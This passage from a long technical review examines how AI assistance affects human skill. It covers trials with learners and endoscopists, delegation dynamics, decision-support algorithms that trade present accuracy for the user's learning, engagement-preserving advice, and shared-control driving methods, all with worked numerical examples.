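In the second trial, the AI group attempted 90% of the problems and solved 79% of those, while the control group attempted 93% and solved 83% of those. If the AI group had also attempted 93% and still solved 79% of them, it would have solved about 73% of all the problems, which closes roughly two fifths of the gap between the groups. Skipped problems probably explain less of the gap than that, because people tend to skip what they find hardest. Most of the gap therefore comes from problems that people tried and got wrong. The control group had also worked through 11 more problems unaided, so the AI group may have missed some practice without losing any ability.

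Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a measure of persistence independent of ability, which seems too strong, since someone who can't do a problem has more reason to skip it. They suggest that people skip because instant answers change their sense of how long a task should take, and because people who never struggle alone don't find out what they can do. Annoyance at losing a useful tool could also cause skipping, and it would presumably pass quickly. In the second trial the control group lost a sidebar too, but theirs held only solutions they had already seen.

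The harm was concentrated among people who had asked for answers. At the end of the second trial, people in the AI group reported how they had used the assistant:

| Use of the assistant | People | Solved alone | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly for direct answers | 189 | 65% | 13% |
| For hints or clarification | 82 | 76% | 5% |
| Not at all | 37 | 89% | 7% |
| Control group | 277 | 77% | 7% |

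People who asked for hints did about as well as the control group, and the groups had not differed significantly on the pretest. This is only weak evidence that hints are harmless, because people chose for themselves how to use the assistant. Those who ignored it (third row) had much the same experience as the control group, yet their solve rate was 12 percentage points higher. The AI can hardly have caused that difference, so these people were probably more able or more motivated from the start, and the three easy pretest problems didn't detect it. The same may be true of people who asked for hints. There is fairly good evidence that hints do less harm than answers, but most of it comes from the programmers' results and the randomized comparison of GPT Base with GPT Tutor, and this table adds only a little.

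### Why assisted performance misleads

A developer who rarely tests people without the assistant will be inclined to estimate their skill from the work they do with it. Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, measured the error this causes. They had 124 American graduates solve puzzles in which five clues determine the order of six objects. Participants worked alone for about eight minutes, then for 20 minutes under one of three randomly assigned conditions, then alone again for about eight minutes. In two of the conditions, they could ask a simulated AI that was always right to reveal the position of one object, but doing so slightly reduced their score.

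In the last phase, people who had requested AI help placed 3.42 objects correctly per minute, 11% fewer than the 3.86 placed by people who hadn't. Some of this gap may be due to who asked, because participants chose whether to request help, and those who find such puzzles hard are likely both to ask more and to do worse later. The group that never asked also combines 42 people who had no AI available with 33 who could have asked but didn't.

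The randomized conditions avoid this problem. Between the first and last phases, speed rose by 1.95 objects per minute for people without AI, 1.66 for those with expensive help and 1.32 for those with cheap help. One would expect this order if easy help displaces learning, but the difference between cheap help and none is significant only by a lenient standard (a one-sided test at the 10% level). All three groups improved, so at most the help reduced their gains. The cheap-help group ended up as accurate as the others, but slower.

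Wu and colleagues then fitted one formula to predict each person's speed in the last phase from their speed in the middle phase. It predicted 0.22 objects per minute too many for people who had used AI and 0.15 too few for the rest. If two people both place four objects a minute in the middle phase, one of them with help, the formula gives them the same forecast, but the one who had help will on average place about 0.37 fewer a minute when working alone. Selection matters less here, because the forecast is too high for people who ask for help whether the help caused the gap or they differed from the start. An objective that inferred skill from assisted work would therefore overrate the users the system had helped.

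After allowing for initial ability, Wu and colleagues found that the share of time a person spent working before asking for help predicted how much she improved, while the number of requests she made did not. One more minute of independent work in the 20-minute phase went with about 1.5% higher accuracy and 2.5% faster answers afterward. This is a correlation and only just distinguishable from zero, but it agrees with the programmers' results. It suggests that the practice term in a model of skill should depend more on a person's own effort than on how often she gets help.

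### Experts who stop looking

Shen and Tamkin's programmers were new to Trio, so that experiment could not show the loss of an established skill. The best evidence for such loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied how doctors who regularly used AI performed without it. Digital Health's *AI assistance may lead to loss of skills in health professionals* describes the design. Four centers in Poland introduced AI at the end of 2021 and afterward performed some examinations with it and some without. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The researchers compared 795 examinations from before the change with 648 from after it, all done without AI.

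The share of examinations that found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. HMP Global Learning Network gives a 95% confidence interval for the fall of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and an odds ratio of 0.69 in an analysis that also included patients' age and sex. Budzyń and Romańczyk told GI & Hepatology News that the size of the drop surprised them and that they had seen it in several centers and among most of the doctors.

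The study had no comparison group of doctors who never received AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have contributed to the result. A change in the mix of patients is an obvious possibility, since the odds of finding an adenoma were 3.6 times as high in people aged 60 or over as in younger people. The analysis accounted for age and sex, but the earlier and later patients may have differed in other ways. Digital Health reports that AI was randomly assigned to some of the later examinations. That would keep staff from choosing AI for the patients most likely to have adenomas, but it doesn't make the earlier and later periods comparable.

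Even if AI caused the drop, the doctors may not have lost any skill. The study ran from September 2021 to March 2022, which seems too short for such experienced people to forget what an adenoma looks like. They may have grown used to a prompt and searched less carefully without one. Budzyń and Romańczyk themselves speak of a change in behavior. If that is right, the effect is more like the skipped problems in Liu and colleagues' study than like forgotten French, and it might reverse once doctors knew that the AI would not return. Detection rates alone can't distinguish lost skill from less careful searching.

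The direction of the effect is also in dispute. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a study by Okumura and colleagues, treats it as a reassuring sign about the same kind of AI. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre noted that AI still finds more cancers overall. In a clinic where the AI is always on, the drop may matter mainly because doctors are supposed to catch the AI's mistakes.

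### Effects over months

Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after about 10 to 15 minutes of help, Shen and Tamkin within the same sitting, and Wu and colleagues within the hour. Oreopoulos and colleagues waited a week before testing, but their study covered only a single lesson. The colonoscopy study covers months of use but has no comparison group.

Short trials can't determine the long-run effect. Suppose one session with an assistant lowers the share of problems a person solves alone by 6 percentage points, as in the second fractions trial. If the effect is gone by the next morning, a year of daily use does no lasting harm. If a tenth of each day's loss persists and nothing restores it, the share falls from 77% to 17% in 100 days. The trial's result is consistent with both cases. It also can't show whether people drift toward one of the two extremes in Huang and Vishnoi's model,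 full skill or total delegation, because that depends on how reliance and skill affect each other over many rounds. Nor do the randomized trials measure how quickly a lapsed skill comes back, which matters because a worker who can recover her French in a weekend has lost much less than one who needs a year.

Companies have records of long-term use, but *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* points out that these come mostly from people who already have the relevant skills, and don't show who is learning or how anyone's ability changes. A trial that lasted months would need a control group willing to work without AI. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35% of the people assigned to work without AI used it anyway, and in the next pilot about a quarter did so despite an explicit warning. Those sessions were short, and keeping people away from AI for a year would be much harder. If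 the control group secretly used AI, any harm would look smaller than it was.

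## Decision support that trades accuracy now for skill later

Short experiments can't measure the effects of years of AI help, but researchers can project them under stated assumptions by modeling how the user's skill changes. An assistant can also use such a model to plan ahead, accepting worse decisions now so that its user makes better ones later.

### Reliance that follows results

In the delegation model of Huang and Vishnoi, a person hands a share $p$ of her tasks to an AI. Her skill is $k$ and the AI's is $k_a$, on the same scale from 0 to 1. The loss on a task is the squared distance between 1 and the skill of whoever did it. Skill and reliance change at these rates:

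$$\frac{dk}{dt}=k(1-k)\big[(1-p)(1-k)-\Delta\,p\,k\big]$$

$$\frac{dp}{dt}=v\,p(1-p)\big[(1-k)^2-(1-k_a)^2\big]$$

In the equation for skill, $(1-p)(1-k)$ is learning from practice, which is largest when she does most of the work herself and still has much to learn. The term $\Delta pk$ is skill decay on the tasks she hands over. In the equation for reliance, she delegates more whenever the AI's expected loss is lower than hers, at a speed set by $v$. The factors in front of the brackets keep skill and reliance between 0 and 1.

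Suppose that $\Delta=2$ and that the AI and two workers all have skill 0.5. At that level, practice and decay balance for someone who delegates a third of her work. One worker delegates 40% and loses skill, so the AI starts to look better than her. She then delegates more and loses more skill, until she has none and delegates everything. The other delegates 25% and gains skill, starts to outperform the AI and takes work back, until she does everything herself. If the AI's skill is 0.8, a worker with skill 0.5 has to start by delegating less than about 11% to end up skilled, so 25% is no longer safe. This split doesn't occur when the share of delegation is fixed. It arises because workers adjust how much they delegate based on results that already reflect their past delegation.

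Huang and Vishnoi's Theorem 3.5 compares such a person with an identical one who has no AI. Suppose she starts out less skilled than the AI and delegates some of her work to it, which at first improves her results. According to the theorem, her results eventually become worse than the other person's and stay worse. The person without AI practices on every task, so her skill rises toward 1 and eventually passes the AI's. The delegator practices less, so she is always less skilled than the other person. Once the other person has overtaken the AI, everything the delegator submits is worse, whether she or the AI did it. The gap shrinks toward zero if she is on the path to full skill, and it is permanent if she is on the other path.

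The reversal comes no later than when the unaided person overtakes the AI, but that may take a long time. The equations imply that an unaided person who starts at a skill of 0.4 takes about 15 times as long to reach 0.9 as to reach 0.5, and about 140 times as long to reach 0.99. A company testing a very capable assistant could therefore see only gains throughout its trial.

The theorem also assumes that practice takes everyone toward perfection while the AI stays at a fixed level below it. On tasks where no amount of practice would let a person match the AI, the reversal need not happen, and delegation could produce better results indefinitely. Huang and Vishnoi also consider people who learn by studying the AI's output. If $\beta$ measures how strongly they learn this way, a person who delegates everything ends up with a skill of $\beta k_a/(\beta+\Delta)$ instead of zero, which is half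 the AI's skill when $\beta$ equals $\Delta$.

### The doctor and the three tests

Neither the person nor the AI plans ahead in that model. The person follows recent results, and the AI does whatever work she gives it. *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (Noti, Donahue and colleagues, 2025) instead models an algorithm that plans ahead. The algorithm chooses which information a person sees, and the person makes the prediction.

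Their main example is a doctor who estimates a patient's risk of infection from test results. The true risk is a weighted sum of the results, $y=c+\sum_i a_ix_i$. The results are independent of each other and rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The doctor has her own beliefs $h_i$ about the weights and uses them to interpret whatever tests the algorithm selects. For a test she doesn't see, she assumes the average result. If $A_t$ is the set of tests she sees for patient $t$, and she knows the constant $c$, her expected squared error is

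$$L(A_t)=\sum_{\text{tests shown}}(h_{i,t}-a_i)^2\;+\sum_{\text{tests hidden}}a_i^2.$$

Hiding a test deprives the decision-maker of its information, but showing it introduces error if she weights it wrongly. Showing a test therefore helps only if the weight she gives it has the right sign and is less than twice the true weight. Noti and colleagues see the same consideration in weather apps, many of which display humidity because people know how to read it, although the dew point is a better guide to discomfort.

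The doctor's skill is the list of beliefs $h_{i,t}$, which is part of the state. Each time she uses a test, her weight for it moves toward the true one, while her weights for hidden tests don't change. The algorithm is given the true weights, her beliefs and how fast she learns. It minimizes the discounted sum $\sum_t\gamma^tL(A_t)$, where a higher discount factor $\gamma$ gives later terms more weight.

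In the example from Noti and colleagues, the doctor greatly overrates test 1, reads test 2 correctly and slightly overrates test 3:

| Test | True weight | Doctor's weight | Cost if shown | Cost if hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.0025 | 0.01 |

For a single patient, the best choice is to show tests 2 and 3 and hide test 1, the most informative of the three. The total loss is then 0.0925. Showing all three gives a loss of 0.2525, which is worse than showing none (0.14).

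Now suppose she sees many patients and learns a test's true weight after using it once. If the algorithm always shows tests 2 and 3, the loss is 0.0925 for the first patient and 0.09 for each later one, because she never learns test 1's weight. If it always shows all three, the loss is 0.2525 for the first patient and zero for later ones. When every patient counts equally, showing all three gives a lower total loss from the third patient on, when the totals are 0.2525 and 0.2725.

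With discounting, the answer depends on patience. The plan without test 1 has a total cost of

$$0.0925+0.09(\gamma+\gamma^2+\cdots)=0.0925+\frac{0.09\,\gamma}{1-\gamma},$$

and the teaching plan has a total cost of 0.2525. Teaching is better when

$$\frac{0.09\,\gamma}{1-\gamma}>0.16,\quad\text{that is, when}\quad\gamma>0.64.$$

Noti and colleagues point out that $\gamma$ can also be the probability of another patient. When $\gamma$ is 0.64, the doctor can expect about 1.8 more patients after the first, which is just enough to offset the extra error on the first.

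Slower learning raises the threshold. If a share $q$ of the doctor's error about a test remains after each use, teaching test 1 is worthwhile only when $\gamma$ exceeds $0.16/(0.25-0.09q^2)$. The threshold is about 0.70 for a doctor who halves her error each time, and 0.90 for one who removes only a tenth of it. It also rises if each patient can have only one test, because teaching test 1 then means giving up test 2. In that case, $\gamma$ must exceed 0.80 even for the fastest learner.

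Choosing $\gamma$ also means weighing the interests of earlier patients against those of later ones. Under the teaching plan, the first patient gets a prediction with nearly three times the expected squared error, and later patients benefit. Noti and colleagues note that in an emergency it may be best to work with what the doctor already knows, even if she could learn more. They also ask whether an algorithm that fits its selection to her beliefs is simplifying the problem for her or manipulating her. They think it reasonable for the algorithm to introduce a doctor to a new blood test, where little is at stake, but object if it leads her to order costly or invasive tests that are less informative than the alternatives.

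### Teach from the start or not at all

Noti and colleagues prove that some optimal plan in their model is always stationary, meaning that it shows the same set of tests to every patient. It is therefore never necessary to begin with familiar tests and bring in the difficult one later.

To see why, suppose that using set B today and set A from tomorrow on is at least as good as starting with A today. Tomorrow the choice is much the same, except that the doctor has become better at reading B. Postponing A again is therefore at least as good, and so is postponing it forever. If A is worth learning, the algorithm should start with it today. The paper also proves that the chosen set becomes more informative as the algorithm becomes more patient, and that a patient enough algorithm picks the most informative set its budget allows. Finding the best set takes little computation, since the algorithm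 can value each test separately and keep those with the highest values.

The same results mean that a slow learner may get no teaching at all. At a patience of 0.8, the doctor who halves her error each time sees test 1 from the first patient on, while the doctor who removes only a tenth of her error each time never sees it. An algorithm that is optimal for each doctor would turn a difference in learning speed into a permanent difference in knowledge.

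The algorithm also has to estimate what each doctor believes, and its estimate may be wrong. Suppose it estimates her weight for test 1 at 0.5 instead of 0.8. It will then show her the test at any patience, because it calculates a loss of 0.04 from showing the test and 0.09 from hiding it. At a patience of 0.5 this is a mistake, and the total loss rises from 0.1825 to 0.2525. The damage is limited because she still learns the true weight. Noti and colleagues show more generally that the algorithm picks the wrong test only when the error in its estimates is large enough to reverse the order of two tests' values. A more serious gap is that they leave out how the doctor gets her feedback. A doctor who rarely finds out whether the patient really had an infection might use test 1 for years and keep overrating it.

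### When tests are related

Real test results are often correlated, which changes the best plan. *Human Decision-Making with AI Assistance under Correlated Features* (Guan, Raman and Fang, 2026) keeps most of the earlier model but lets the doctor infer hidden results from visible ones. If two tests have correlation $\rho$ and she sees only one result, $x_1$, she takes the other to be $\rho x_1$.

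When tests are correlated, hiding one no longer protects the doctor from misreading it, because she infers its result from the tests she sees. In the earlier example, she gives test 1 a weight of 0.8 instead of the true 0.3. Leaving test 3 aside, if tests 1 and 2 have a correlation of 0.5 and she sees only test 2, she estimates test 1's result as half of test 2's and gives that estimate far too much weight. Her expected squared error is 0.13, compared with 0.09 when the tests were independent. If she knew the true weight of test 1, it would be 0.0675. Teaching her about test 1 therefore helps even with patients who never have that test, so it can be worth running the test for a while and then stopping.

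Guan and colleagues solve one case exactly. Two tests are equally important, the doctor starts by ignoring both, only one test is possible per patient, and each use divides her remaining error by $\alpha$. Always running the same test is optimal only when the correlation is at most

$$\rho^*=\sqrt{\frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma/\alpha^2}}.$$

Above that level, alternating between the tests is better. With $\alpha=1.1$, the threshold is about 0.62 at a patience of 0.9 and about 0.23 at a patience of 0.99. The alternation goes on forever here because the two tests are equally good. Guan and colleagues prove that, except in ties like this one, an optimal plan varies the tests for some time and then settles on one set, a pattern they call explore-then-commit. The exploration is for the doctor's benefit, since the algorithm already knows the weights.

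They also prove that, with any nonzero correlation, the best stationary plan can be arbitrarily bad compared with the best plan overall as patience approaches 1. This result is less damaging than it sounds, because the proof uses a learning rule picked to produce it, in which one early look at a test permanently corrects a bad belief. In their simulations, stationary plans remained optimal when correlation was weak. The best plan's loss was 93% of the best stationary plan's loss at a correlation of 0.5 and 53% at 0.99, so at the higher correlation the stationary plan nearly doubled the loss. For one simulated doctor with a patience of 0.99, the best plan kept switching tests until round 49 at a correlation of 0.6, and past round 150 at a correlation of 0.99.

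Correlation also makes planning much harder. The algorithm can no longer value each test separately and add up the values. Guan and colleagues prove that finding the best plan is NP-hard, so no known method solves all large cases quickly. They offer approximations that did well in simulation. Neither study included human participants, so it is unknown whether real doctors would learn more from varied tests.

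### Why these algorithms teach at all

Under both objectives, the doctor's skill has value only because she makes the later predictions, and better beliefs make those more accurate. Noti and colleagues justify leaving the decision to her by citing regulations and ethical principles that keep humans accountable for consequential choices. They observe that an algorithm predicting on its own would use all the information available to it. In the example, it has the true weights, so it would run all three tests and make no error from the first patient on. Letting the doctor practice on any patient would only add to the loss, so there would be no benefit in teaching her, however much weight the objective gave to later patients.

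Occasional outages would not change this. Suppose the system decides alone except during outages. The doctor could practice today, with a loss of 0.2525, or incur the same loss on the first patient of the first outage, when discounting makes it count for less. Teaching her in advance is worthwhile only if errors during an outage do more harm than errors in practice, or if she can practice without anyone acting on her answers.

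The objective therefore rewards teaching because a human has to make the decision. If a hospital dropped that rule because the algorithm had become more accurate than its doctors, the same objective would stop producing skilled doctors. A designer who wants people to stay skilled for any other reason, including that they value the skill for its own sake, has to add a separate term for skill to the objective.

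### Learning from records of real users

Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) do give it one in *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, and they test the result on people. Their method is offline, so the system learns from existing records rather than by experimenting on users as it goes, and it needs no formula for how people learn.

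Participants read about a fictional person and chose the more suitable of two sets of exercises. Someone who wants to become more flexible, for example, should do pilates rather than skip rope. On each question the system could take one of four actions:

- give no help;
- give an explanation without a recommendation, such as the fact that pilates improves flexibility;
- give a recommendation with an explanation;
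- offer both on request.

The state includes which of four concepts decides the question (exercise intensity, the person's goal, safety or a medical condition) and whether the AI's suggestion is right. It also includes two rough measures of the participant's skill, her score on three opening questions and her past accuracy on the concept, and whether she is low or high in "need for cognition", a personality trait that reflects how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. The concept has four possible values and each of the other four variables has two, so there are 64 states.

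The reward has separate terms for present accuracy and learning:

$$r=(1-\lambda)\,r_{\text{now}}+\lambda\,r_{\text{later}}.$$

The first term is 1 if the participant answers the current question correctly. The second is 1 if she later answers a test question on the same concept correctly without help. The weight $\lambda$ plays the same role as $w$ in the example of the office worker's French.

A participant's later test answer isn't known when the system acts, but it is in the recorded data, so Buçinca and colleagues could credit each action with that answer afterward. This allows even a myopic system to account for learning. Their combined policy has $\lambda=0.5$ and a discount factor of 0, yet each action's reward includes its apparent effect on a later test.

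The data came from 142 people who received the different kinds of help more or less at random. Q-learning then produced an accuracy policy ($\lambda=0$, $\gamma=0$) and a learning policy ($\lambda=1$, $\gamma=0.99$) for each level of need for cognition. The accuracy policy mostly recommended an answer when the AI was right and often withheld help when the AI was wrong. The learning policy gave explanations without recommendations more often to people low in need for cognition than to others. People high in the trait seemed to learn well enough from full recommendations.

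Buçinca and colleagues compared these policies with each other and with the ordinary design, which always gives a recommendation and an explanation:

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 316 | 964 |
| Questions in the main phase | 21 | 15 |
| Unaided test questions, before and after | 6 and 6 | 9 and 9 |
| Accuracy in the main phase: accuracy policy against ordinary design | Better | Better |
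| Unaided test: learning policy against ordinary design | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Unaided test: learning policy against accuracy policy | Better only for people low in need for cognition | No significant difference |

Optimizing for accuracy worked. In the first experiment, people high in need for cognition who used the accuracy policy were right 75% of the time, compared with 71.4% for the AI alone and 59% for people alone. But the system had information about which of the AI's suggestions were wrong, which Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic. A real system would have only an estimate of its own uncertainty. This information must account for much of the success, because it lets the system withhold advice that would mislead.

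Optimizing for learning mostly failed. In its one success, the learning policy beat the accuracy policy but not the ordinary design, which makes the result ambiguous. The accuracy policy may have taught people unusually little because it withheld explanations whenever the AI was wrong, even though those explanations still stated true facts about exercise that people could learn from. The comparisons with the ordinary design are also imprecise. For people low in need for cognition in the first experiment, the results are compatible with anything from a loss of about a third of a standard deviation to a gain of about half of one.

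Buçinca and colleagues suggest several causes. The second experiment had fewer questions to learn from, and the explanations covered facts about exercise, but the task also required people to weigh one need against another. They also suspect that the signal was weak, which the design supports. In the original records, each unaided test had only one two-choice question per concept. Someone who had learned nothing would be right half the time, and the algorithm would attribute that lucky guess to the help she had received.

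Better data would not be enough if none of the available actions taught people much. The most promising action was giving an explanation without a recommendation. In the second experiment, people low in need for cognition learned more when they always received this than under the ordinary design, but wrong explanations also misled them more often. The evidence is thin, because a comparison of all the policies together found no significant effect on learning. When people had to request the advice, those low in need for cognition did so only 21% of the time in the original records, compared with 52% for the others, so for many of them this option amounted to no help.

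The hints and tutors in earlier experiments gave people more guidance than a one-line fact does. The method of Buçinca and colleagues could choose among such forms of help if the records contained them. It would also need tests given long after the session, which typically took about 14 minutes in the second experiment.

### Withholding advice to keep people listening

An assistant may also withhold help for a long-term goal unrelated to the user's skill. Steyvers and Mayer (2025), in *When not to help*, describe a driver whose car warns of a collision every time she parks in her garage. She learns to ignore the warnings, including those she needs. Their planner withholds advice so that she will still follow its advice later.

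The important part of the state is her engagement, the probability that she follows advice. The system can't observe engagement, so it infers it from her decisions. In the main simulation, without help, she is always right in familiar situations and right 30% of the time in unfamiliar ones. The advice is always correct. Engagement falls by 30% of its current value when she gets advice she didn't need. It rises by 30% of the distance to its maximum when advice prevents a mistake or when she makes a mistake on her own. The reward counts only correct decisions.

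If she starts fully engaged and then gets five unnecessary warnings in a row, the chance that she follows the next one falls to about 17%. In an unfamiliar situation, she would then be right about 42% of the time even with advice, whereas a fully engaged driver would always be right. The planner avoids this by staying silent in familiar situations. In a simulation of 100 decisions, its user was right 91% of the time, compared with 85% with constant advice and 77% with none. In wider simulations with the same default settings, its lead over constant advice shrank to three percentage points (86.6% compared with 83.6%). Steyvers and Mayer have not yet tested their assumptions about engagement on people.

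The model has no variable for skill. The user is right 30% of the time in unfamiliar situations however often she faces them, so the planner can't gain by letting her practice. It gives her the answer in these situations, where she has the most to learn, and gives no advice in familiar ones. When Steyvers and Mayer lowered her unaided accuracy in familiar situations to 80%, the best policy was to advise her every time, although a user that accurate might benefit a good deal from working alone.

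An algorithm like the one Noti and colleagues describe would, if it gave enough weight to future performance, let the user make mistakes in unfamiliar situations so that she made fewer later. A company could not tell the two systems apart by measuring only how often its assistant stayed silent. It would have to examine which tasks the assistant left to the user and how well she did the difficult ones on her own.

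## Shared control that keeps the operator learning

A doctor using decision support makes the prediction herself, so she knows which judgment was hers. In shared control, also called shared autonomy, a person and a machine steer a vehicle or robot together, and the person may not know which of them produced a given movement. Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Proximal State Nudging*, give two reasons to care about the operator's skill even when a machine is helping. In motor racing, surgical training and rehabilitation, skill is the purpose. In a semi-autonomous car or aircraft, the operator may have to take over when the automation fails.

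### How blending hides mistakes

The standard design, called blending, takes a weighted average of what the two want to do:

$$a_{\text{shared}}=\alpha\,a_{\text{expert}}+(1-\alpha)\,a_{\text{student}}.$$

Here $a_{\text{student}}$ is the person's steering, $a_{\text{expert}}$ is the machine's, and $\alpha$ is the machine's share of control, between 0 and 1. When the controls are buttons, whose inputs can't be averaged, $\alpha$ is the probability that the vehicle follows the machine.

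Suppose a bend calls for 10° of steering, a learner turns 30°, and $\alpha$ is 0.8. The car turns 14°. She oversteered by 20°, but she sees the car turn only 4° too far. If she reduces her steering after each lap by the error she sees, she will still be turning about 8° too far after four corrections. By then the car is off by less than 2°, which she may not notice. Without the machine, the same habit would have fixed the error with one correction.

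In *Shared Autonomy for Proximal Teaching*, an earlier study by the same group (Srivastava, Iranmanesh and colleagues, 2025), a participant who drove a simulated race car with $\alpha$ at 0.8 said, "it was hard for me to know how to improve my driving skills".

An assistant can intervene less without helping the operator learn more. The copilot in *Shared Autonomy with IDA* (2024) takes over only when its action has a higher expected value than the pilot's across all the goals the pilot might have. This leaves the pilot free to pursue her own goal, and it improved performance with simulated pilots. But the rule has no term for what she learns, so it would correct a harmless mistake she could have learned from.

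### Stochastic Q-Bumpers

Bragg and Brunskill (2019), in *Fake It till You Make It*, argue that an assistant should often help in a way that also promotes learning or maintains skill. They call this learning-compatible performance support. It is an early statement of the goal but perhaps not the first, since Srivastava and colleagues also cite a paper by Wada from the same year on combining driver assistance with skill development.

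The algorithm, Stochastic Q-Bumpers, depends on how costly a mistake is. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the total reward to expect from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting perfectly from then on. The cost of the learner's choice is

$$\Delta Q(s)=Q^*(s,a_{\text{expert}})-Q^*(s,a_{\text{student}}).$$

In Srivastava and colleagues' implementation, the machine does nothing while this gap is below a threshold. Above the threshold, it replaces the learner's action with the expert's, with a probability proportional to the gap. Suppose the threshold is 10 points and the probability of replacement is the gap divided by 50. A 3-point mistake always stands, a 20-point mistake stands 60% of the time, and a 50-point mistake never does. The learner therefore experiences the results of small errors and some moderate ones, while the machine prevents the largest ones.

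$Q^*$ assumes perfect play after the mistake, which a novice can't manage. Drifting wide in a corner may lose an expert 5 points but send a beginner into a spin. The machine recalculates the gap in each new state, so it may still intervene before she spins, but the first gap is too small to reflect her risk.

Bragg and Brunskill report that their method greatly improved learning while still providing a high level of support in several domains, including a complex flight-control task. But it is hard to apply to people. According to Srivastava and colleagues, the method assumes that learner and expert both update by Q-learning, and it needs nearly optimal values for every action. A Q-learning program can learn from any action and its outcome, including one that someone else chose, but a person at the controls may credit a good landing to whatever she was doing at the time.

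### Turning the zone of proximal development into a number

Srivastava and colleagues start instead from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's zone of proximal development, the gap between what a learner can do alone and what she can do with help. Teaching is supposed to work best on tasks within this zone.

Their 2025 method, Z-COACH, computes the gap for each skill. A student drives some laps alone and some with help. The program divides the track into segments, scores the student on each segment under both conditions, and weights the difference by how much the segment depends on the skill:

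$$\text{zpd}(z)=\sum_i p_{z,i}\,\big(\text{score}_i^{\text{assisted}}-\text{score}_i^{\text{alone}}\big).$$

Here $p_{z,i}$ is the probability that segment $i$ calls for skill $z$. Srivastava and colleagues paid a professional racing coach to watch videos of 20 students and rank steering, braking and throttle in the order he would teach them. For the ten who had driven with strong help ($\alpha=0.8$), the computed order agreed with his more than 90% of the time. It agreed significantly less when the calculation left out how students drove with help. So the measure captures something a coach looks for, at least in ten novices on one track.

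Proximal State Nudging computes the gap for each state instead of each skill, and uses it while the person drives:

1. The system estimates the learnability of a state $s$, written $\phi(s)$. This is the expected reward from $s$ with help, minus the expected reward from $s$ without it, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. One model predicts reward from assisted episodes and another from unassisted ones, and the system takes the difference.
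2. It reduces its share of control where learnability is high, from $\alpha$ to $\alpha'=\alpha\,(1-\phi(s))$, so that the learner can see the results of her own actions there.
3. It simulates several short continuations, or trajectories, under shared control.
4. It gives each trajectory $\tau$, of length $T$, the score

$$J(\tau)=w_1\,\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=0}^{T-1}\phi(s_i)+w_2\,R(\tau),$$

where $R$ is the ordinary task reward and $w_1$ and $w_2$ are weights. It takes the first action of the best trajectory and then plans again.
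5. From time to time it collects new episodes with and without help and updates $\phi$, because what the learner finds difficult will have changed.

None of these steps requires a rule for how people learn, whereas the patient algorithms of Noti and colleagues and of Guan and colleagues need one. The learnability term replaces a forecast of later gains, and $w_1$ plays roughly the role of patience in their models. As a result, the formula doesn't guarantee that practice in a "learnable" state teaches anything.

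### One corner, worked through

Suppose a novice approaches a bend, and rewards run from 0 to 1. Let the rescaling divide each gap by 0.5, and let $\alpha$ be 0.8:

| Position | Reward alone | Reward with help | Gap | Learnability $\phi$ | Machine's share $\alpha'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the racing line | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.72 |
| Wide of the line | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.8 | 0.16 |
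| At the edge of the gravel | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.64 |

The system compares three short trajectories, one through each position, with task rewards of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2. With both weights at 0.5, as in the experiments, keeping to the line scores 0.50, going wide scores 0.70 and approaching the gravel scores 0.20. The system therefore guides her wide and leaves her 84% of the control once she is there. If she then turns 20° too far, the car turns almost 17° too far, so the error is hard to miss. If the weights add up to 1, the system guides her wide whenever $w_1$ is above 0.3 and otherwise keeps her on the line.

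### When "too hard" scores high

Srivastava and colleagues say that states that are too hard for the student have low learnability, because she will do badly there with or without help. That was true of the gravel in the table, but only because the help was too weak to save her. If the same novice had a machine that could recover from almost anything, her reward at the gravel's edge would rise to 0.90 with help and stay at 0.10 without it, making the gap 0.80, the largest of the three.

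If we rescale so that a gap of 0.80 becomes 1, learnability is about 0.06 on the line, 0.5 when wide and 1 at the gravel. With equal weights, the trajectories score 0.48, 0.55 and 0.60, so the system steers her toward the gravel. It does this because help would be so useful there, but the taper then sets the machine's share to zero and leaves her without help where she most needs it. The task reward protects her somewhat, since in this example any $w_1$ below about 0.44 keeps her away from the gravel. It protects her less if the simulated trajectories are too short to include the crash.

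Whether the claim holds therefore depends on $\alpha$. In the simulations, Srivastava and colleagues used an $\alpha$ of 0.1 and, as they describe, scores were low for both easy positions and remote ones. For the driving trials, they estimated learnability with an $\alpha$ of 0.8, at which rescue is much more plausible. The highest scores on the race track were around a tight, fast turn near the end of the lap. Novices may have been about to master that turn, or the machine may simply have saved them most often there, and the gap would be large in either case.

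Measuring the gap with weak help would reduce the problem, but in the Z-COACH study weak help ($\alpha=0.05$) matched the coach's ranking less closely. Another repair would be to multiply the gap by the reward the learner gets alone. In the example, that gives 0.045 on the line, 0.16 when wide and 0.08 at the gravel, which restores the sensible order. Someone would have to test whether it also picks out the states where people improve.

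### Simulated landings

Srivastava and colleagues first tested the method in LunarLander, a simple game in which a program fires engines to land a spacecraft. The students were neural networks that learned by a form of Q-learning, which suits Q-Bumpers. After 300 episodes, students trained with Proximal State Nudging landed better on their own than those trained with Q-Bumpers, blending, another assistance method or no help. While assisted, they earned rewards comparable to those of the Q-Bumpers students, and they crashed far less during training than students with no help.

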